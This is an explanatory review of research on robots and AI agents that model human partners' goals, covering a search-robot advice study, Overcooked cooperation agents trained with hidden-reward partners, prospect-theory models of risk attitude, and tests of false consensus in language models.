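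The lower intention to rely on the adaptive learner is harder to interpret. Bhat and Shi suggest that even slight adjustments may have made the robot seem unpredictable, and they cite research on teamwork in which being able to predict a teammate is vital. But people agreed with both robots at 36 of the 40 sites, so the adaptive learner's advice cannot have been far from what they wanted. The result could also be due to chance, since seven independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would give at least one false alarm about 30% of the time, though the true figure is probably lower because these seven measures overlap. But the trust questionnaire and the performance score also favoured the non-learner, though not significantly. This experiment is too small to settle whether people dislike a robot that keeps adjusting weights that were already good, but the question is worth testing.

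### How much evidence there is

All 54 participants were students at one university, with an average age of about 22, and they faced danger only in a game. Because they had only two goals to balance, the robot had a single number to learn, and with only two actions to choose from, it was easy to tell whether the robot had recommended the better one. Bhat and Shi say that the learning method extends readily to more goals, though it then requires more computation, but that the success of advice becomes difficult to judge when there are many actions. They also expect most people to favour health in a task like this one. If priorities were more evenly divided, they think personal adaptation might help even with an informed prior.

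The 2024 chapter by Bhat and colleagues reports on the same 24 people as Experiment 2. The average age, age spread and number of women are the same in both, and the results match on all seven measures to the second decimal place. The chapter is therefore not a separate demonstration that adapting builds trust, although the literature can appear to contain three.

The 12-person study by Bhat and colleagues is probably an early part of the same experiment. It used the same three strategies and uniform prior, also with Michigan students, and the researchers wrote that they were collecting more data. The average ages are also compatible, since the other 12 participants would have averaged about 20.9 years old if these 12 were among the 24. The study found that the adaptive learner received significantly more trust than the non-learner and more agreements than either alternative, but it adds little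 or no independent support. The evidence that adapting helps when the robot starts with a poor guess therefore comes from at most 36 people, and more likely from 24.

No later experiment appears to have repeated the comparison with new participants. The publication list on Shreyas Bhat's website contained none as of February 2026. The closest follow-up deals with a different simplification, that a person's priorities stay the same throughout a mission. Bhat told the University of Michigan that removing this assumption was the next step, since someone running out of time may start to take more risks.

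In *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2025) used the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to learn how people's reward weights change with the situation. They then compared two simulated robots, one whose weights varied in this way and one whose weights stayed constant. The robot with varying weights gained more trust and performed better, especially when missions covered a wider range of situations. The researchers had chosen the risk levels to bring out a difference between the robots, and they describe the work as a starting point for a future experiment with people.

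UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* describes related British military trials of whether people trust an AI system more, and hand more medical decisions to it, when its values match theirs. Participants learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. The results were still being analysed when the article was written.

In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. They first measured how each person set priorities when treating casualties, such as how much weight they gave to their own safety or to members of their own unit. Each participant then saw decisions by several AI systems, some that closely matched their priorities and some that did not, and rated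 their trust in each system.

Participants trusted systems more when the systems' decisions were closer to their own. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one priority and 0.23 when they differed on several, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants who were willing to delegate had to choose between a matched system and a standard one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. These results support the link between shared priorities and trust among professionals and on a different task. They do not replicate the Michigan comparison, because the participants judged finished decisions and never worked alongside a system that was learning from them.

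## What happens when the robot and the human must act together?

The Michigan robot left every decision to the soldier. But when two agents share a workspace, the value of each action depends on what the other agent does next, and a robot that misjudges its partner's goal can ruin work the partner has begun.

Researchers often study this with Overcooked, a video game that Micah Carroll and colleagues simplified into a test for AI in 2019. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each step, a cook can move one square, wait, or interact with the object in front of it, for example by putting an onion in a pot. A pot with three ingredients starts cooking by itself. A cook must then fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter, and both cooks receive the same points for the soup. These points are the task reward, which a human player may not care about.

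### The assumption inside self-play

The standard way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it plays many games with a copy of itself. The two copies settle on conventions, such as always walking clockwise, and the agent often fails with a partner who has other habits. Researchers therefore train a final agent with a varied pool of partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) fills the pool with self-play agents from separate training runs and earlier, less skilled versions of each. Two related methods, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) and Trajectory Diversity (TrajDiv), also reward the partners for behaving differently from one another.

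Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, point out that every partner in these pools learned to maximise the task reward. Some are clumsy and some walk the other way round, but they all try to get the highest score, so the final agent learns to work only with partners of that kind. This is the own-reward assumption again, though it isn't written anywhere in the code. A designer could find the search robot's copied weights in its planner and change them. The assumption is much harder to notice in a self-play agent because it comes from the choice of training partners.

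### Onions in the tomato soup

Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the problem. Onion soup and tomato soup are each worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is still the better choice. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to cook only onion soup, and so did the final agent. When a human partner started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and made the soup worthless.

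Even when the pot is empty, the agent must predict what its partner will add. Suppose the partner will fill the rest of the pot with tomatoes with probability p, and otherwise with onions. If we ignore the longer walk, starting with an onion is worth 20(1 − p) points and starting with a tomato is worth 20p. An agent that has only worked with partners who cook onions behaves as if p were zero, so it would spoil every pot it started with a partner who always brings tomatoes.

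### Training with hidden rewards

Yu and colleagues define a hidden-utility Markov game to describe partners with other goals. Like an ordinary two-player Markov game, it has states, actions and a rule for how the players' actions change the state. But one player maximises the task reward, while the other maximises a hidden reward that only that player can see. A solution is a pair of policies where neither player could increase their own reward by changing only their own policy.

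For any fixed way of playing, there is provably some hidden reward that makes it part of a solution. The proof starts from the person's behaviour and uses the exponential rule from the bounded rationality model to construct rewards that make frequent actions more valuable than rare ones. The result covers only people whose choices depend solely on the current state of the kitchen, which excludes anyone who changes strategy after watching the agent for a while. The construction also leaves part of the reward function free, so many hidden rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward that reproduces how someone cooks may not be what that person wants.

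The training method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), begins by inventing preferences. Yu and colleagues list events in the game, such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, and draw a random reward weight for each one:

hidden reward = sum over events of (weight of the event × number of times it happens)

In Distant Tomato, one possible draw gives the partner 20 points for picking up a tomato, 10 for putting one in a pot, −5 for picking up an onion and zero for everything else. This partner earns 90 points for gathering the ingredients for a tomato soup and loses 15 for gathering those for an onion soup. Other draws produce stranger partners, including some that lose points for delivering soup or gain them for spoiling a pot.

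For each of 36 draws of the hidden reward, the researchers train a biased partner on that reward alongside a second agent that maximises the task reward. Many of the biased partners behave alike, because different weights can lead to the same best strategy. To select a varied set, the researchers count how often each partner causes each event. They start with one partner chosen at random and repeatedly add the one that makes the set most varied, until it has 18. They then add 18 ordinary partners from MEP, which maximise the task reward.

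The final agent trains against random members of this pool of 36. Its memory of the game so far lets it adjust to the partner's habits, but it is never given the hidden rewards and doesn't calculate an estimate of them.

In tests with software that imitates recorded human players, the average score without filtering fell from 107 to 84 in a kitchen called Counter Circuit and from 160 to 139 in one called Coordination Ring. Yu and colleagues attribute the drops to the near-duplicates. But the average score in Coordination Ring was still 158 with a pool of all 36 unfiltered biased partners and no ordinary ones, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

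### Scripted partners and real ones

Yu and colleagues first tested strong preferences with partners that follow a hand-written script. One partner only puts tomatoes in pots, and wanders around when it can't. Another spends half its time putting tomatoes in pots and half delivering soup. They tested both partners in Distant Tomato and in Many Orders, a three-pot kitchen that accepts onion soup, tomato soup and one mixed recipe.

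| Scripted partner and kitchen | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes only, Distant Tomato | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Tomatoes and delivery, Distant Tomato | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Tomatoes only, Many Orders | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Tomatoes and delivery, Many Orders | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

In the first row, the three baselines delivered about one soup per game and HSP delivered about 14. The gap is much smaller in Many Orders, where tomatoes are part of ordinary good play. The baselines can therefore work with a tomato cook if tomatoes also make sense under the task reward. The scripts were new to the HSP agent, but the random weights had produced some training partners that preferred tomatoes.

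The final training in Distant Tomato also gave agents a bonus for fetching a tomato when a pot already held only tomatoes and the partner wasn't carrying one, and a penalty for starting a tomato pot themselves. These shaping rewards never faded below half strength. The researchers describe such shaping as common to all the methods, so it cannot explain HSP's lead by itself. The other agents' training partners hardly ever started a tomato pot, so those agents had little chance to earn the bonus. But HSP might not have learned to help so well from the points for soup alone.

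The study with people gave a more modest result. Sixty volunteers, most of whom had never played Overcooked, were split evenly across five kitchens. They first played freely with four agents and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. In Distant Tomato, the baselines put an onion into a partly filled tomato pot 0.37 to 0.41 times per game, and HSP did so 0.21 times. HSP correctly added a tomato to such a pot 1.41 times per game, which the baselines never did. When the human preferred onions, HSP scored 340 and the baselines scored 325 to 344, so preparing for partners who prefer tomatoes did little to lower HSP's score with those who prefer onions.

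Preparing for them didn't raise the total score either. Averaged over all games in Distant Tomato, HSP scored 319 and the baselines 322 to 336, a small difference given that scores typically varied by 60 to 80 points. A spoiled pot means one fewer soup, so 0.4 spoiled pots per game lower the score by about 8 points out of more than 300. Players had also been told to score as highly as possible, and anyone who noticed that their partner cooked only onions could do the same. Yu and colleagues anticipated this and treated the players' opinions as the more important measure. Players generally agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen.

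HSP improved scores with human partners most clearly in layouts where preferences between soups didn't matter. In Many Orders it scored 383, against 317 to 324 for the baselines, largely because it used a middle pot that they tended not to use. In Counter Circuit it delivered about one more soup per game than the best baseline and was better at passing onions across the counter. Training with unusual partners seems to have made the agent more flexible in general.

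### An agent that still wants the points

Apart from the training bonuses, the final HSP agent maximises the task reward. It helps with tomato soup because a finished one earns 20 points and a spoiled one earns nothing. Its whole advantage comes from expecting partners with other rewards. The Michigan team's non-adaptive learner made a similar change and gained almost nothing from it, but that robot only gave advice. In a shared kitchen, adding an onion either provides a third of a soup or ruins it, depending on what the partner is cooking.

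The agent therefore helps only with preferences that also earn points. Another of Yu and colleagues' scripted partners keeps putting dishes on the counters, which earns none. With this partner in Counter Circuit, HSP scored 79 points and the baselines scored 53 to 57. The higher score means that HSP coped better with the clutter, but it doesn't show that HSP did more to satisfy the partner's preference.

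### Wrong reward or unfamiliar kitchen?

Many failures in Overcooked have a simpler explanation. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that agents fail with strangers largely because the stranger leads them into situations they never met in training. An agent that can do every step of making soup may stand still because a plate is on an unusual counter.

To test this, the researchers trained ten agents separately by self-play, then paired them with one another. They also trained ten agents that started their games from a wider range of situations. Before each round of training, they had these agents play in all pairings and saved every tenth state. Each agent then practised from those states, but only with a copy of itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention.

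| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with own copy | Ordinary training: with a stranger | Wider starts: with own copy | Wider starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two other kitchens, ordinary agents already played about as well with strangers as with themselves. Scores with strangers more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, although gaps of 71 and 44 points remained, respectively. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar situations cause much of the difficulty in playing with strangers. But all of these agents maximised the same reward, and onion soup was the only dish, so the experiment could not test what happens when partners have different goals.

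The tomato case looks partly like a problem of unfamiliar situations. In Distant Tomato, adding an onion to a pot that already contains a tomato makes the soup worthless, whatever the partner wants. To avoid this mistake, an agent only needs to have learned what a half-filled tomato pot is worth, and the FCP agent had almost no chance to learn that.

Gessler and colleagues' method assumes that the human shares the robot's reward, so it collects situations from games between agents that all maximise the task reward. In Distant Tomato, such agents would probably all cook onions, so the saved states would contain few or no tomato pots and give the robot little or no practice with them. A designer could add those states by hand, but would first have to think of a partner who prefers tomatoes.

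If the designer did so, the agent would probably learn to finish tomato pots, which might recover a good part of the 250 points that separate HSP from the baselines with the tomato-only script. An empty pot would still be a problem, because the agent has to infer from the partner's earlier behaviour that tomatoes are coming, and practising with its own copy would teach it to expect onions. Neither research group ran this experiment, so we can't say how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

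Gessler and colleagues' new kitchens suggest that there are limits to what familiarity can fix. In the closest parallel to the tomato case, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to infer it from the first cook's choice of ingredients. In the small version of this kitchen, starting from more varied states cut the gap between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger from 138 points to 54. In the larger version, the gap fell only from 140 to 138.

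Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared variety in kitchens with variety in partners more directly. They first used a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals, and tested agents with new partners on new maps. Agents that had practised only with themselves on many maps scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a varied pool of partners. The method that combined both kinds of variety also scored highest with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens it had never trained in. But every partner in the pool maximised the shared reward, so an agent trained this way might still add onions when its partner wants tomato soup.

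### Newer work on partners with preferences

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, tested agents with partners that have hidden rewards. For each of 36 training partners, they took an agent trained specifically to work with that partner. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict from a record of recent games what each of these specialists would do. With a new partner, the network starts with an empty record and adjusts as the record fills up, without further training.

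In a version of Coordination Ring with several recipes, CooT scored 50% of what a specialist would score with the same partner, while HSP scored 33% and MEP 19%. With only one recipe, all three scored between 47% and 49%. Expecting hidden preferences therefore helped most when partners could choose what to cook, which fits the tomato result. The test somewhat favours HSP over MEP, because the researchers created the test partners in much the same way as HSP creates its training partners.

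The ranking changed when the agents played with people. In a study of 36 participants in the one-recipe Coordination Ring, CooT averaged 63.5 points, MEP 53.0 and HSP 40.5, and half of the participants chose CooT as the best agent. Yu and colleagues had also found no advantage for HSP in this kitchen, and their participants ranked MEP above it. Training with randomly biased partners therefore doesn't reliably produce a better partner for people, at least in a kitchen with one recipe.

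Preferences can also change during a game. When Wang and colleagues swapped one biased partner for another, CooT took one to six games to recover. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar test with a mid-game swap. A version of the agent that updated its beliefs in a fixed way kept so much weight on the first partner's strategy that it never adjusted to the second.

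People adapt to the agent too, which makes scores harder to interpret. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a kitchen game where two cooks who cannot talk can make three salads, each requiring an ingredient from both cooks. They first trained partners that adapt to the other cook, then trained the final agent with those partners. When playing with 25 people, this agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for the strongest earlier method.

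In simulation, this agent usually succeeded by leading. It committed to a recipe first in about 80% of games, and when it did, the partner followed 84% of the time. That works well if the partner doesn't mind which salad they make, but the score would be the same if a person wanted a different salad and gave way. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals to future work.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) goes further and rewards the agent during training for moving the team towards patterns of play that scored well in the past. In a test with 30 people, some played alone with the agent and others played in pairs with it. For each team size, the agent significantly outscored both comparison agents in one of three kitchens, for example with 251 points against 217 and 174. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the learned patterns may not include the kinds of cooperation that people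 would prefer. For example, an agent of this kind might well push for onions when its partner prefers tomatoes.

In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) instead let people set some of the agent's reward weights. During training, the agent received random weights, which it could see, for actions such as putting onions in pots and delivering dishes. Players could later encourage these actions, discourage them, or leave them neutral. In an experiment with 116 people, participants rated the agent as more effective and more enjoyable when they could set its weights, even after the researchers accounted for the score.

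Participants earned a bonus for every dish, but the settings they chose also suggest that they cared about more than points. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one action and discourage the other, even though different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think participants wanted a partner whose behaviour they could predict. But each person had only three rounds per kitchen to try the controls before the final choice, so some may not have found the settings that scored best.

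## What if they share a goal but weigh risk differently?

Two people who both want as much money as possible can still choose differently when the outcome depends on chance. Offered either $100 for certain or an 80% chance of $130, many people take the $100. The gamble is worth $104 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward would choose it. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses this choice to show how a robot can misjudge a partner even when the two agree on how good every outcome is.

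The bounded rationality model cannot explain the popular choice, because it never predicts that most people will choose the option with the lower expected reward. With a consistency coefficient κ of 0.1 per dollar, the model predicts that 40% of people will take the sure $100. At κ = 0 it predicts 50%, and no value of κ gives more. A robot that uses this model will therefore never expect a person to be more likely to take the $100 than the gamble, however many people it watches take the $100.

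Economists call people risk-averse if they prefer a sure thing to a gamble with a higher expected reward. The "extremely risk-averse" pair in the search simulation didn't fit this definition, because the partners put a very high weight on health but still judged actions by expected reward.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people choose under risk. It adjusts both the rewards and the probabilities in the expected-reward calculation. A value function turns each reward R into the value that a person perceives:

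v(R) = R^a for gains

v(R) = −λ × (−R)^b for losses

The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1. When they are below 1, an extra $10 matters less when added to a large sum than to a small one. The number λ sets how much losses count compared with gains, and a person with λ above 1 is loss-averse. If λ = 2.25 and a and b are equal, losing $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as winning $100 feels good.

A weighting function then changes the probability p of a gain:

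π(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

Losses use the same formula with an exponent d in place of c. When the exponents are below 1, the formula overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The theory is called "cumulative" because of how it weights gambles with several possible gains. It ranks the gains from best to worst and weights each one by how much π rises when its probability is added to those of the better gains. With only one possible gain, the weight is π(p). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst.

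Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person has a = b = 0.88, c = 0.61, d = 0.69 and λ = 2.25. For this person, the sure $100 has a value of 57.5 and the $130 prize has a value of 72.5. The 80% chance of winning counts as only 61%, so the gamble has a value of 44.0. That makes the gamble worth about as much as a sure $74. They would prefer the gamble only if the chance of winning were above about 95%, whereas someone maximising expected money needs only 77%. *Probabilistic risk sensitivity and loss aversion in cumulative prospect theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) builds a measure of risk sensitivity from probability thresholds of this kind.

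Most of the effect in this example comes from how the person weights probabilities. If they treated the 80% chance as 80%, the gamble would be worth 58.0 and would still narrowly beat the sure $100. This matters because a designer could write the value function into the human's reward function, as an ordinary difference in rewards, but couldn't do the same with the weighting function. A person who distorts probabilities this way isn't maximising the expected value of any reward function.

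In the search task, the robot can mispredict the human even when the own-reward assumption is correct. Suppose the soldier and the robot both have a weight of 0.55 on health. Wearing armour then has a guaranteed penalty of 4.5, and meeting a gunman without it has a penalty of 5.5. At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, going in without armour has an expected penalty of 4.95, so the robot recommends armour. A soldier with the typical parameters treats the 90% as about 77% and would rather go in without it. This soldier would want armour only if the threat probability were above about 94%. Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice, because every outcome is a loss and λ scales them all equally.

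The same person may avoid one gamble and seek out another. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) gives the example of people who prefer a sure $500 to a 10% chance of $5,000, but would risk a 10% chance of losing $5,000 to avoid a certain loss of $500. The formulas reproduce this pattern if they leave probabilities unchanged. With the typical parameters, they predict the opposite choices, because a 10% chance of winning counts as 19% and a 10% chance of losing counts as 17%. Someone who weighed probabilities this way would buy both lottery tickets and insurance, so a robot that labeled them only "risk-averse" would be wrong about the lottery tickets.

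### A yellow light and a tower of cups

Kwon and colleagues first tested the theory's predictions on 30 people online. Participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they stopped, they would pay a late fee, and if they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had to decide within eight seconds.

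Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because they chose the better option 93% of the time in other trials where one option was much better than the other.

The researchers then fitted both models to people's choices. The models did equally well when the light usually turned red, but only cumulative prospect theory could account for people stopping when it rarely turned red. Part of its closer fit is to be expected because it has five more adjustable numbers, and Kwon and colleagues warn that it could overfit when data are scarce. The stronger evidence is that most people chose the option with the lower expected reward, which the bounded rationality model can't predict with any setting. But some of them may have stopped because they think running a red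 light is wrong or dangerous, which would give them a different reward function from a driver who only minds the ticket.

The next task was to build a tower of five cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. A quicker, unstable design earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In preliminary studies, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time, according to the researchers' account for the Stanford AI Lab.

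With Tversky and Kahneman's typical parameters, cumulative prospect theory would have predicted the wrong tower. It weights the 20% chance of success as 26%, which gives the unstable tower a value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The theory can describe the builders' caution, but the robot had to learn suitable parameters from people's choices.

Ten people then built towers with the real arm and were encouraged to score as many points as possible. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the bounded rationality model and one with a robot that used cumulative prospect theory. The bounded rationality robot predicted that people would build the unstable tower, so it reached for the cup that tower needed. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so this robot often got in their way. One complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

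Teams finished significantly sooner with the other robot, and its arm travelled a significantly shorter distance. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with it, though their preference for it fell just short of statistical significance. As in the shared kitchen, better prediction alone helped, because a wrong prediction could send the arm after the same cup as the person.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the choice of tower to risk aversion, but some participants may instead have disliked seeing a tower fall. To someone who minds a collapse as much as losing 2 points, the unstable tower is worth 19.4 points on average, so the stable one is the better choice even if they don't distort the probabilities. The robot should reach for the same cup in either case, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about a new task. Someone who dislikes collapses might take an equally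 risky gamble in which nothing falls, and a robot that had learned that the person is risk-averse would not predict this.

### When the robot expects the wrong attitude to risk

A robot that allows for its partner's attitude to risk can still misjudge it. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang of Arizona State University studied this in an experiment they summarise in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They trained one robot policy to work with a range of risk-averse partners and another to work with risk-seeking ones. Each participant then played seven risky games, pursuing a target together with a robot. The 2×2 design crossed the person's attitude to risk with whether the robot's policy assumed that attitude or the opposite one.

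Smith and Zhang induced these attitudes by telling the two groups different things about the penalties. Participants in the risk-averse condition heard that a large penalty was likely, and those in the risk-seeking condition heard that a small penalty was unlikely. The researchers analyzed 38 participants and excluded eight people who didn't behave as intended for their condition.

When the robot was wrong about its partner's attitude to risk, teams earned significantly less reward and completed significantly fewer tasks, both with people and in simulation. Games also took longer, and the human's actions became harder to predict. Compared with teams whose robot assumed the right attitude, those with a risk-averse human took more risks and those with a risk-seeking human took fewer, so in both cases the team acted less as the human wanted. In a questionnaire, participants rated the mistaken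 robot as less trustworthy, and their trust in it fell over the series of games.

The way Smith and Zhang induced the attitudes limits what the experiment can show about cumulative prospect theory. Suppose one player expects a 50% chance of losing 10 points and another a 10% chance of losing 2. The average loss is 5 points for the first player and 0.2 for the second, so the first should be more careful even if both maximise expected reward. The experiment therefore shows the harm done by misjudging how cautious a partner will be, whatever the reason for the caution. Excluding people who didn't follow the instructions may also have made the effects look larger than they would be among ordinary users, whose attitudes are less distinct.

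The robot's mistake in this study also differs from the own-reward assumption. Smith and Zhang chose which attitude to risk the robot would expect, and the wrong one was always the opposite of the human's. A robot that assumed its partner maximised expected reward, as many robots do themselves, would usually be less wrong. The results are good evidence that a wrong model of the partner damages performance and trust, but that model needn't be a copy of the robot's own way of choosing.

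### Learning the partner's attitude during play

The obvious remedy is for the robot to estimate its partner's attitude to risk from what the partner does, but this is harder when each side adjusts to the other. In *Risk-Sensitive Cooperative Games for Human-Machine Systems*, Capponi and colleagues (2017) point out that cooperation becomes a strategic game when the machine can't observe the human's preferences and the two differ in their sensitivity to risk, even if their objectives are aligned. For instance, a cautious person might take a long detour partly to show the machine that they dislike risk.

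Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built a robot that learns in this way. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others believe and want. They tested the robot in a version of the onion-soup game with puddles on the floor. In the published code, ASU RISE Lab's *Risky Overcooked*, a cook who steps into a puddle while carrying something may slip and lose it. The cook can cross the puddle and risk having to fetch another onion, take a longer route around it, or pass the onion to the other cook over a counter. Risk-averse pairs learn to cooperate to avoid the puddles, while risk-seeking pairs work more independently and walk straight through them.

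The robot prepares before it meets anyone by learning a policy for each of a range of attitudes to risk. Its training adapts Q-learning, a standard method in which software keeps an estimate Q of the long-run reward from each action and corrects it step by step. Smith and Zhang's version lists every situation that could follow an action, together with its probability, and scores each one by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of carrying on from there. It then applies cumulative prospect theory to this list instead of taking the average:

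Q ← Q + η × (prospect-theory value of the list − Q)

Here η controls the size of each correction. With suitable parameters, a policy can learn to walk around a puddle even where crossing it would be better on average. The training also assumes that each cook makes some errors in responding to the other and reasons through only a limited number of steps about what the other will do. This requires no recordings of people playing, because the theory supplies the range of attitudes toward risk.

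During play, the robot keeps a probability for each attitude to risk that its partner might have. Each time the partner acts, the robot multiplies each probability by how likely a partner with that attitude was to take that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking partners cross a puddle 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A robot that starts with equal probabilities and sees three crossings in a row would be 79% sure that its partner was risk-seeking. It can then play the policy it learned for such partners.

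In simulation, this adaptive robot coordinated better with partners whose risk attitude was unknown than did a robot that assumed a rational partner. Smith and Zhang report significant improvements in team performance, how smoothly the two worked together, how predictable they were and how well the team respected the partner's risk preferences. This comparison is closer to the own-reward assumption than the 2×2 study is, since the non-adaptive robot expected its partner to maximize expected reward. But the adaptive robot both predicts its partner's attitude and aligns its own play with it. The comparison included no counterpart to the non-adaptive learner, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

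Smith and Zhang conclude that the method will work with real partners who have these biases. Their evidence is limited, because the simulated partners probably chose by the same theory that the robot used to interpret them. A real person may cross a puddle because they are in a hurry or haven't noticed it, and the robot would count either as a taste for risk.

Even a partner who fits the model can mislead the robot for a while. In the example above, a risk-neutral partner has a one-in-eight chance of crossing three times in a row, which would leave the robot 79% sure of the wrong attitude. Given the losses such mistakes caused in the 2×2 study, Smith and Zhang plan to have the robot account for its uncertainty before committing to a policy. They also want it to explain its reasoning after a bad outcome, which they hope will repair the person's trust.

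## Do language models assume that people want what they want?

Some newer robots plan with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model can suggest the robot's next action and predict the human partner's goal. Its developers usually use rewards during training, but the finished model has no list of reward weights, such as one for delay and one for injury, that it could apply to the partner. Researchers therefore can't find the own-reward assumption by reading the code, and have to infer it from the model's answers.

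A model can project its preferences onto people only if it has some, and current models do seem to have them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

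To test for projection, a researcher can compare a model's own choices with its predictions of other people's. A match doesn't prove projection, because the model may have common tastes. If it prefers tea to coffee and predicts that 60% of an office does too, it may be right. The model is projecting if its prediction is wrong in the direction of its own choice, or changes when its preference changes. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) used a test of this kind on 73 people, who took turns choosing for themselves and predicting someone else's choices. Their choices were almost unrelated to their predictions, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.20, none of them significant. Such a test needs participants who differ from one another, but a single language model often makes the same choice every time.

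### The false consensus effect in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, ran into this problem when they tested language models for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to see their own choices as relatively common. They used four stories from the 1977 study by Ross and colleagues. In one, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. In another, a supermarket asks a customer for permission to use their filmed praise in a commercial. The other two are about a speeding ticket that contains errors and a vote on the space programme. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, Meta's LLaMA 2 70B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Each model played 40 students, who differed only in name, gender and nationality.

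When the models could choose freely, they often made the same choice for all 40 students. GPT-4, for example, always chose to write the paper alone. The researchers therefore inserted each option into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, then asked what percentage of the student's peers would choose each one. For each option, the table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate was when that option was the recorded choice. The figures for people come from the 1977 study.

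| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The models' gaps averaged 10.6 points, a little over half the average for people. Twelve of the 16 gaps were statistically significant, but this means less than it would with 40 real students, because the researchers had turned off random variation in the models' answers. As a result, even LLaMA 2's gap of 1 point counted as significant. In the term paper story, Claude 3 always answered that 60% of peers would agree with the student, whichever choice the researchers had inserted.

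These gaps may not be a bias. By Robyn Dawes's argument, one student's choice is evidence about other students, and someone who knew nothing else could justify a gap of 33 points. Only Mixtral's gap in the supermarket story was larger.

The gaps also probably have little to do with the models' own preferences, since the researchers supplied the choices. As a check, Choi and colleagues looked at the four cases where a model had freely chosen different options for different students. Two showed gaps of about 20 points and two showed almost none, much as before. GPT-4's gap on the space programme was 20 points whether the model or the researchers had made the choice. The estimates seem to have depended on which choice appeared in the conversation and very little on who had made it.

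The speeding ticket story is the clearest evidence against projection. When free to choose, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral contested the ticket for all 40 students. Yet all three estimated that most peers would pay the fine, even when the recorded choice was to contest it. LLaMA 2's estimate was 70%. If the models had projected their own choices onto people, they should have predicted that most students would contest the ticket. In the other three stories, the models predicted that most peers would share the models' usual choice when that was the recorded choice, but those choices may simply have been popular.

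Changing the prompt often changed the effect. In the supermarket story, adding a paragraph of reasons for the other option reversed the gap in all four models, from 40.5 to −33.0 points in Mixtral's case. But many of these paragraphs began with "I chose" and then contradicted the recorded choice, so the models may have taken the later statement as the student's real decision. A paragraph about unicorns travelling to an ice cream party raised LLaMA 2's gap from 1 point to 37, though it should have made little difference if a stable preference were behind these estimates. Asking Claude 3 to reason step by step cut its gap from about 25 points to 7, and also asking it to review its reasoning cut the gap to 2. The same review raised GPT-4's gap from 8 points to about 25.

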